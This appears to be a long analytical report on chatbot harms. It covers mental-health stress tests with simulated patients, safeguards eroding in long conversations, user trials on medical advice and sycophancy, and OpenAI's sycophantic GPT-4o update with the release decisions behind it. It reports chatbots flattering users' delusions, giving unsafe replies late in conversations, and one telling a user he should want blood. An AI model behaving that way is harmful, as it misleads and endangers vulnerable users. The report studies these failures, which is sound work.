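The scores also don't measure how often chatbots answer badly in everyday use, because the patients were deliberately trying to make them fail. The University of Oxford, where some of the SIM-VAIL researchers work, makes this point in its announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Medicine*.

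### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In SIM-VAIL, chatbot replies generally became more concerning as a conversation went on, fastest with simulated patients who had mania or psychosis. The judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so the rise does not come from the judge reading a longer and more alarming transcript. Some of it may come from the simulated patients, who kept looking for a weakness. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some went wrong almost immediately, and others recovered after a period of concerning replies.

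OpenAI had noticed the same problem in real use. In August 2025 it wrote that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. As an example, it said ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

One likely reason is that a model continues the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it agreed with a man's delusion in its last twenty replies, agreeing again fits best. The replacement experiment supports this, because changing a single earlier reply made later ones safer. OpenAI uses the same effect in its testing. According to the system card for GPT-5.1, a later model, OpenAI's hardest test conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from older models, so the new model has to break an existing pattern.

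The danger may also be spread across several messages or conversations. A man might mention on Monday that he has stopped his medication, on Wednesday that he no longer needs sleep, and on Friday that he wants help planning a long drive. The last request is harmless by itself. A filter that reads one message at a time will miss the connection, and so will a model that starts each conversation without access to earlier ones.

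OpenAI said in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. SIM-VAIL stopped after ten exchanges, which is short compared with the hours a day that Adam Raine's family says he spent on ChatGPT.

#### Safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way to address danger that is spread across several conversations. When a conversation contains signs of a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, a specially trained model writes a short factual note called a safety summary. The software keeps the note for a limited time and shows it to the chatbot only if it is relevant to a later conversation. Safety summaries are meant to make the chatbot more careful, unlike ordinary memory notes, which can make it more sycophantic.

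OpenAI reports two sets of improvements from May 2026. Within a single long conversation, its training updates raised the rate of safe replies by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Across several conversations, tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, showed improvements of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

The post does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, which would cut unsafe ones by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so an error in a summary could affect a user's later conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, so the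 extra caution seems to have little downside for most people.

### Testing the model and testing the product

SIM-VAIL tested its nine chatbots through an API, which lets other software send messages directly to a model. People who use the ChatGPT or Claude app get the whole deployed system, including its instructions and filters, so a model might do better or worse in the app than it did through the API.

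This point was central to a dispute over election information in autumn 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions that voters commonly type into Google. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one question in three, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten.

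Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had done part of the work through the API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by NPR. Neither side's evidence shows how large the difference was, but the two versions can differ. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve replies to people who ask whom or what to vote for, and changing those instructions alone does not alter the model that other software reaches through the API.

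*Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI also worked on the product by connecting ChatGPT to voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. This safeguard suits facts like deadlines, which change after a model has finished training, but it only works if the chatbot uses the information correctly. Anthropic reported that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of its test prompts about the midterms, but a search does not guarantee a correct answer.

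The tested products refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A single accuracy figure for a chatbot can hide a gap like this between groups of users.

For mental health, Transluce compared the API and the apps more directly, with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that the apps were not generally safer than the API, except that they displayed banners with crisis resources. This makes API tests such as SIM-VAIL more informative about what people see. It also suggests that most of the improvement in these apps has come from the models and not from what the apps add to them. Transluce could not test older models such as GPT-4o in their original apps because the companies had already withdrawn them.

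### From better answers to fewer injuries

None of these studies measured whether better answers led to less harm. OpenAI, Weilnhammer and colleagues, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, and Transluce all scored replies, but none counted suicides, hospital admissions or relapses before and after a model improved. The election researchers likewise counted answers that could mislead voters, but didn't count how many voters missed a deadline. OpenAI's 65% cut in poor answers could therefore have prevented many injuries or very few.

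A safer model probably prevents some harm. Some users act on what a chatbot tells them, so a chatbot that no longer praises a man for stopping his medication removes one possible cause of a relapse. But an answer can meet every clinical standard and still fail to change what the user does. Platformer points out that users can easily ignore messages suggesting a crisis hotline or a break. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

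A company could test whether a safer model reduces injuries by giving an update to a random half of its users first and comparing injuries in the two halves. But injuries are rare, even among people at high risk, which makes an effect hard to detect. About 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1 in 1,000 of them would injure themselves in a month, as assumed earlier, the 600,000 people using the old model would have about 600 injuries. If the new model prevented 10% of injuries, the other 600,000 would have about 540. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 34, so a gap of 60 would not be convincing, but a gap of 120, from a model that prevented 20%, would be.

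Such a trial would also need medical records that chatbot companies do not normally hold, and a company would find it hard to defend withholding a model it believes is safer for long. Researchers could instead look for a drop in injuries after a known date such as 3 October 2025, as others did with the British limits on paracetamol packs. But most people in the injury statistics would not have been using ChatGPT in a crisis, so even a large benefit to those who were might be too small to detect in the total. Trials that measure what real users understand and decide after talking to a chatbot can be much smaller, because people make decisions far more often than they get hurt.

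## Testing what users do with a chatbot's answers

Before a chatbot's answer can lead to an injury, a person has to read it, decide whether to believe it, and act. The formula represents this step as $i$, the chance that a bad answer leads to injury if nobody steps in. Four large experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured parts of this process. They recorded what people understood, decided, did and felt after using a chatbot, but did not count injuries.

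When people do badly with a chatbot, the cause may be a human factor such as poor judgement, a model fault such as a misleading answer, or an interaction in which an ordinary human habit does damage only because the model handles it badly. Researchers can tell these apart by changing either the model or the users and keeping the other the same. If similar people do better with a different model, the original model was part of the problem, and if people with some training do better with the same model, the untrained users' lack of skill was part of it too.

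### Medical decisions with and without a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), compared models working alone with people using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of these situations. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

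The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
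| Control group | Better than the people using models | About the same as the people using models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

#### Where the right answer got lost

A relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, although the same models named one about 95% of the time when given the full scenario. Many users had left out important information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

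The second loss came after the conversation. At most about a third of the final answers named a relevant condition, so roughly half of the people who had seen one on the screen must have left it out. The choice was not easy, since the models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Participants also listed only 1.3 conditions each, and a short list is less likely to include a right answer even when the choices are sensible.

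Adam Mahdi, whose Oxford lab ran the trial, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models have the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it". Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask, and this difficulty may therefore not be only a human factor. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final one in 66 cases. Some of the models' errors also had nothing to do with missing information. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

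#### A chatbot that asks first

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tried changing the software instead of the users. They randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a Google chatbot. In one version the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. The other four versions asked follow-up questions to draw out more information. Two of these versions used the standard questions that medical schools teach, and two chose their own.

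Clinicians then checked the results for 517 participants who had reported a diagnosis from a health care provider. The researchers counted the chatbot as accurate if the right diagnosis was among its five suggestions. Accuracy was about 28% higher on average in the four interviewing versions than in the one that let the user lead. The chatbot's own questions worked about as well as the medical schools' questions.

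Developers can therefore repair much of the first loss without teaching users anything, so the Oxford result is best classed as an interaction with a partly technical remedy. Breda and colleagues did not test whether the same is true of the second loss. They measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not whether users understood it or went to a doctor.

Other people can also affect the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a test of ChatGPT Health in which some scenarios included relatives or friends who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases this changed the recommendation significantly, mostly towards less urgent care. A relative who insists that the symptoms are probably nothing could therefore make the chatbot's advice worse, even though the formula counts relatives among those who might prevent an injury.

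The Oxford figures probably don't describe today's chatbots, because the trial ran from August to October 2024. Its participants were also acting out symptoms, without the pain or fear that might make a real patient more or less careful. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but left open whether real users would benefit. They had reason to be cautious, because simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time with the same models, and their scores hardly predicted those of the human participants.

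### Following a chatbot's advice

In the Oxford trial, people often left out what the chatbot had got right. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found much more compliance. The researchers, most of them at the British government's AI Security Institute, had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most participants to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group to chat about hobbies.

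Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported that they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies from GPT-4o. The two trials' results are closer than they look, because a 20-minute conversation can contain many suggestions, and someone who acted on only one could reasonably report following the advice. People may also adjust their answers to please the researchers.

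Participants were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, and 62% followed advice on the most serious problems. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user slightly raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

This looks like a human factor, and it suggests that $i$ could be large. But the researchers judged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them, so the trial measured how readily people follow mostly sound advice. If people follow dangerous advice just as readily, preventing harm depends almost entirely on the model, but if they would reject most of it, users are already a strong safeguard. Researchers could test this with advice that is wrong but harmless. They could also present the same suggestions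 as coming from a friend or a doctor to learn how much of the compliance is specific to chatbots.

#### No lasting gain in well-being

The advice made no lasting difference to well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but at the follow-up the two groups had similar well-being.

The trial also shows why a comparison group matters. About 6 to 8% of participants had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up, but the rates were much the same in every group, including the one that had discussed hobbies. Without that comparison, the worsening could have been mistaken for evidence that the advice was harming a minority of users. Everyone had talked to a chatbot, though, so the trial cannot show how they would have fared without one. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that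 it also provides little evidence about people in a crisis or about months of heavy use.

### Four weeks of regular use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 participants use a chatbot for four weeks. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, about 11 per person per day.

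The researchers varied the chatbot's mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the topic of conversation (personal, impersonal or the user's choice). They then measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They found no significant effect from the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

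The second result gets more attention, but the experiment offers less support for it. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, so they could test whether either one made people lonelier, but they did not assign the amount of use. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use chatbots heavily, or both may be true. All three explanations fit the finding, noted in *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), that a subset of the most isolated participants accounted for the negative outcomes in this trial and a related one.

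Finding no effect also does not show that the voices or topics are harmless. With about 327 people for each way of talking, the study could easily have missed a small effect, or a larger one confined to a few vulnerable people. To separate a human factor from an effect of the product, researchers would have to limit chatbot time for a random half of the heavy users and see whether their loneliness fell. A third group with no chatbot would show whether any amount of use was worse than none.

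### Sycophantic advice about quarrels

The final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to a reply or a chatbot that endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour in a conflict.

| Participants | What they did | Rating of themselves as in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
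|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Read a reply about an imagined conflict, in a warm or a machine-like tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| 801 | Read a reply about an imagined conflict, labelled as coming from a person or from AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| 800 | Discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got the sycophantic version with those who got the disapproving one. Most of the measures are ratings, but the messages participants wrote to the other person show the same pattern. About 75% of those who had read the disapproving version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

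Of the four experiments, this one gives the strongest evidence of a model fault, since the groups differed only in what the chatbot wrote. The sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did at the time. But there was no neutral reply and no group without advice, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people humbler rather than flattery making them more stubborn. The effect was also smallest in the live experiment, the most realistic of the three, and quarrels are very different from psychosis. The man who wants to hear that he was right to stop his psychiatric medication might respond to praise in the same way, but the stakes were lower for everyone in these experiments.

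As in the earlier version of the study, users preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality. In two of the experiments, they were also 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Each participant saw only one version, so no one compared the two directly. Some participants described a chatbot that merely echoed them as "objective" or "fair". The preference for agreement is a human factor, but training a model on user approval can make it more sycophantic.

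### What 19 chat histories can show

All four experiments left out the kind of people described in the worst reports of harm. Researchers at Stanford studied such people directly. They analysed 391,562 messages, about 20,600 per person, from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them.

Records like these can show what a short test misses, such as whether a belief appeared first in the user's messages or the chatbot's, and how replies changed over months. They can also show developers what to test for. But they can't show how common such harm is, because the researchers chose people who had already reported it. The sample is still 19 people, however many messages they wrote, and a few prolific writers can dominate the totals.

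The sample cannot establish a cause either. Suppose that a chatbot had endorsed a delusional idea in 17 of the 19 histories. Researchers would need to compare these with 19 histories from equally heavy users who had come to no harm. If the chatbot had also endorsed a delusional idea in 17 of those, the comparison would give no reason to blame endorsement. If it had done so in only five, endorsement would be a plausible cause, though people with stronger delusions might still draw more of it from the chatbot. A Reddit study has a similar limit. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts and found that trouble with self-control was the most common theme, but one of their two sources was a forum called r/ChatbotAddiction, where people are likely to post about that problem.

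Dohnány and colleagues argue that such cases arise from the interaction between user and chatbot, not from either alone. In their account, a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot adapts to it and replies in kind, and the user takes the reply as outside confirmation and returns with a firmer belief. If they are right, interrupting either side should weaken the loop. So far they have demonstrated this loop only with simulated users.

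Even a complete chat history leaves out the user's state of mind. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) points out that two people can write similar messages in very different states, and that some of the psychiatric patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and that patients donate their chats, which researchers could link to hospital admissions and self-harm.

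### Measures aimed at users

Companies and legislators often try to lower $i$ by informing users or limiting what they do, but there is little evidence that this works.

#### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some laws now require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI. The closest evidence on whether these reminders work comes from the labelling experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Participants who thought a reply came from AI trusted it less and rated it lower than those who thought the same reply came from a person. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how far the sycophantic reply swayed them.

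The experiment tested a single label on a single reply, so it does not prove that reminders repeated over months of conversation are useless. But it suggests that they correct the wrong belief. Someone who trusts a chatbot because it seems more impartial than a person will not become more sceptical on hearing that it is a machine. In the labelling experiment, sycophancy had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Dohnány and colleagues also cite a study in which changes in people's beliefs depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on whether they thought it was conscious.

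Another argument is that reminders may hurt isolated users. Many of them already know they are talking to software, and that may be why they do it. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that people with social anxiety may favour chatbots because there is no risk of rejection. Telling such a person that nobody is there adds no information and may worsen the loneliness that led to the conversation. If the reminder also makes them stop confiding in the chatbot, and they have no one else to turn to, they lose a source of support.

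A reminder might instead prompt someone to call a friend, and people who avoid others because a chatbot is easier may never learn that they can tolerate company. None of the four experiments tested either possibility. A trial would need to report results for isolated users separately, because a reminder that slightly helped most people and badly hurt a few could look harmless on average.

Reminders that a chatbot is not a person seem most useful for someone who believes it is one, but the chatbot's own messages can work strongly against them. Morrin describes a 25-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who provoked the police into killing him. ChatGPT had told him that it was a woman whom OpenAI had killed, and that he should want blood. A banner saying that ChatGPT is software would have been one line against all of that. Training the model not to write such things has to come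 before adding reminders.

#### Break prompts

A prompt to take a break can prevent harm only if the user stops and using the chatbot less is better for them. The trial by Fang and colleagues did not show that using a chatbot less would help. A company can easily count how many people close the app after a prompt, but it can't tell from that count whether they slept, saw a friend or opened another app.

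A hard limit on conversation length does not depend on the user's cooperation. In 2023 Microsoft temporarily capped conversations with its Bing chatbot because the chatbot was more likely to behave in unintended ways in long ones. A cap may work even if the user returns at once, because in a new conversation the model no longer continues the pattern of its earlier replies. In that case the benefit comes from the technical change rather than from the user taking a break.

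Ending a user's conversation abruptly has its own risks. Morrin notes that therapy that ends too early tends to have poorer results, and that callers to crisis lines often improve during the call, so an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement. Morrin doesn't claim that this proves any chatbot rule harmful, but it is a good reason to test different ways of ending a conversation and to measure users' sleep and urge to continue afterwards.

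#### Warnings

Luettgau and colleagues told all their participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution, and three quarters of those who discussed a problem followed the advice. There was no unwarned group, so the study can't show whether the warning reduced that share from, say, 90% or had no effect.

Less compliance would not necessarily have been better, since nearly all the advice was harmless. If a general warning made people discard a tenth of all advice, they would lose many good suggestions for each bad one they avoided. A warning is useful if it makes people reject bad advice more often than good advice, and researchers can detect this only in a trial that includes both. A warning that appears only when a user mentions something like stopping medication might work better than a standing notice, but the software would have to recognise when to show it.

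#### AI literacy

Teaching people how to use chatbots could address some of the problems in the Oxford trial. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, and got narrow answers. A short guide could advise people to describe every symptom, ask what else it might be, and check which possibility is the most dangerous. Researchers could give the guide to a random half of the participants and compare their decisions with those of the other half. Bean and colleagues did not test such a guide, though they saw some users steer a conversation away from the chatbot's mistakes.

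Familiarity with AI does not seem to protect people by itself. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, experienced chatbot users were somewhat more likely to follow the advice, and the effects of sycophancy in the *Science* experiments persisted after the researchers accounted for familiarity with AI. The researchers suggest lessons modelled on inoculation, a method from misinformation research that teaches people to recognise a manipulative technique before they meet it. They have not shown that such lessons work. Attendance figures or quiz scores would not show this either, because someone can define sycophancy correctly and still enjoy being told they are right.

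When software can do the same job as a literacy lesson, as the chatbots that asked questions did, it also helps people who never took the lesson. The case for teaching literacy is stronger where no developer can help, such as when a teenager has to judge whether a friend relies too much on a chatbot.

#### Parental controls

Parental controls let a parent restrict a teenager's use of a chatbot, for instance by setting hours or switching off features. They work only if a parent turns them on and the teenager stays on the supervised account. The experiments provide little evidence about these controls, because none of the four trials tested them. Bean and colleagues also recruited only adults, and the average participant in the *Science* experiments was 38.

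The number of families that switch on parental controls would measure only uptake, and, as with seat belts, the people who use them may be those who need them least. Suppose that controls covered 20% of teenage users and prevented 60% of the harm those users would otherwise suffer. If every teenager faced the same risk, the controls would prevent 12% of all harm to teenage users. If the covered teenagers would have suffered only 5% of that harm, because their parents were already paying attention, the controls would prevent 3%.

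Parental controls could also discourage a teenager from confiding in a chatbot without making it easier to confide in a parent. A useful trial would offer a random half of a large group of families help setting up the controls, then compare self-harm, sleep and use of other chatbots between the two halves, including the families that declined the help.

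## Examining how companies decide what to release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter its users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Few release decisions by a chatbot company are as well documented. OpenAI published its own account within a week, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The two accounts describe a technical fault in how engineers trained the model and an organisational fault in how the company weighed objections to it.

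### How a new reward weakened an old one

OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to a model separately and then combine them into one update. In April they combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

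An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look safe separately can do this. Suppose again that a model agrees 20% of the time with the man who stopped his medication, and that training reweights its answers by the earlier formula with $\beta = 10$. The primary reward scores a correcting answer 0.3 higher than an agreeing one. The thumbs reward adds 0.2 to the agreeing answer's score, and a second change, perhaps a different mix of training text, adds another 0.2.

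| Rewards in use | Answer with the higher score | Share of answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | Correcting, by 0.3 | 1% |
| Primary reward and one change | Correcting, by 0.1 | 8% |
| Primary reward and both changes | Agreeing, by 0.1 | 40% |

Engineers who tested either change by itself would find a model that still corrected the man more than nine times in ten.

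OpenAI has not published the weights it gave to its rewards, but Meta has published its weights for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model, keeping the rewards for helpfulness and safety the same and varying the reward for answers likely to receive a heart emoji. They then randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to the three versions.

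| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations early. Safety scores also fell. The program that predicted hearts gave low ratings to some proper refusals, since users rarely like being refused, and filtering its training data barely helped. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so reactions to a small share of messages shaped the model for everyone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an overly agreeable chatbot may do the most damage.

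Han and colleagues could see that something was wrong because a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye is obviously broken. Engineers need a test designed to detect when a chatbot praises a bad decision, because that behavior may just seem warm.

### The tests and the people who objected

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
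| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers thought it was slightly off |
| A/B test, which gives different versions to different users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of the automated tests in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although Fortune pointed out that the Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A sycophancy test alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI used its existing tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block a launch.

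OpenAI's managers therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few experts' unease. They released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision OpenAI later called wrong. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, an outside analysis of the episode, Lambert (2025) finds the mistake understandable because slightly odd models are common, their oddness is hard to describe, and AI researchers are used to trusting what they can measure.

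An A/B test is also much better at detecting popularity than rare harm. Suppose 100,000 people try each version, and 51% of those using the new one return the next day, compared with 50% for the old. That difference of 1,000 people is more than four times what chance would typically produce. If the new version also pushed one user in 50,000 into a crisis, that would be two people. OpenAI would probably have missed them, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of distress.

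After the release, OpenAI watched user feedback for two days. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected little change, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

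### Where the two accounts differ

According to both accounts, training on user feedback contributed to the problem, and favourable user data outweighed testers' unease. The accounts differ on three other points.

| | OpenAI | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| What testers noticed | A change in tone and style; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing | Excessive validation and eagerness to keep talking; three employees say the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy |
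| What the A/B test favoured | A version that users liked | A version that users liked and were more likely to return to each day |
| What the rollback restored | A model with "more balanced responses" | A March version that was also sycophantic |

The disagreement about what the testers knew affects the diagnosis most. If they had only a vague feeling, managers could have learned what was wrong from a sycophancy test. If they had already identified the fault, OpenAI knew enough to act and failed to. The accounts could both be accurate if testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but left it out of their formal results.

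The reporting does not settle why user data prevailed. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside OpenAI. A company spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Lambert rejects the theory that OpenAI deliberately made the model addictive, and reports that leading figures in training chatbots' behaviour were not thinking about retention at all. Even if they are right about their own work, the product could still come to favour retention, because somebody else chooses which version to release. The forum essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that this outcome is likely wherever companies select models through A/B tests, though it infers which measures they use.

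OpenAI has an interest in presenting the release as an honest mistake. Many of the employees who contradict this account spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, so readers cannot tell how close each was to the decision. Neither account includes the A/B results.

### The version OpenAI kept

OpenAI internally called the April update HH and the March version that replaced it GG. Sam Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to GG anyway because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

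HH was available for about four days, while GG was the default for most of the roughly 130 days between late March and the arrival of GPT-5 in August. If the two versions did equal harm per day, HH would account for about 3% of the total. If HH were five times as harmful per day, its share would be about 14%. Keeping GG was probably more consequential than releasing HH, although it attracted far less attention.

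Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not say how many of the crises happened under each version, and stopping HH could not have prevented all of them. Adam Raine, for example, died on 11 April, two weeks before HH was released.

Like the incident databases, these cases are incomplete, and they cannot establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved* reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot, so it might account for most of the cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. A fair comparison would need the number of crises per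 hour of use for each model, among users with similar histories.

OpenAI had reason to investigate before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Searching conversations for signs of distress then might have revealed the danger of GG in time to replace it.

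### Which change would have prevented the release?

A sycophancy test would probably have caught HH, since ordinary users noticed the flattery almost at once. Such a test was feasible because Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But its effect would have depended on the passing mark. A test that HH could fail only by being much worse than GG, the version before it, would have used a model that was already too agreeable as the standard. A fixed limit on how often a model may endorse a user's mistake could have stopped both versions, if exceeding it blocked the launch.

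A different reward might have kept HH from becoming sycophantic. OpenAI could have given the thumbs data less weight, or rewarded the model only when an answer was also correct. Han and colleagues suggest a similar change for Meta's chatbot, counting hearts only for answers that already score highly on helpfulness. But OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to several changes acting together, and GG was sycophantic without the April changes. Removing the thumbs reward might have produced a mildly sycophantic HH that passed every check and stayed in use for months.

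Giving the objectors authority to stop the launch would have required no new technology. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had already said that HH felt wrong. With a veto, it could have held the update until someone worked out why. But a veto based on feel can also delay good updates. If testers felt uneasy about five updates in twenty and only one of the five was harmful, the company would delay four good updates, which might include safety improvements. There is also no report that the team objected to GG.

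Which of these changes matters more depends on the measure. They tie on frequency, since the reward, the missing test and the overruled objection were all present. The veto is the strongest candidate for preventing this one release, because it would have worked with what people knew that week. Over the whole spring, a better reward or a strict test could have prevented more harm, since either might also have changed GG. The test probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because it takes little work to run again on every later version. Authority matters most for control, because a failed test doesn't stop a release unless somebody must act on it.

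OpenAI's strongest promised reform combines technical and institutional safeguards by adding sycophancy tests and treating poor behaviour as grounds to block a launch. This is better than relying on the software or the staff alone, but it works only if managers block a version that fails the tests even when it is the more popular one.

### Do safer models lose users?

People involved in training GPT-4o told reporters that OpenAI credited the model with large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. When OpenAI replaced it with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

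In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* relays a report that engagement measures were taking precedence late in training and that some employees objected.

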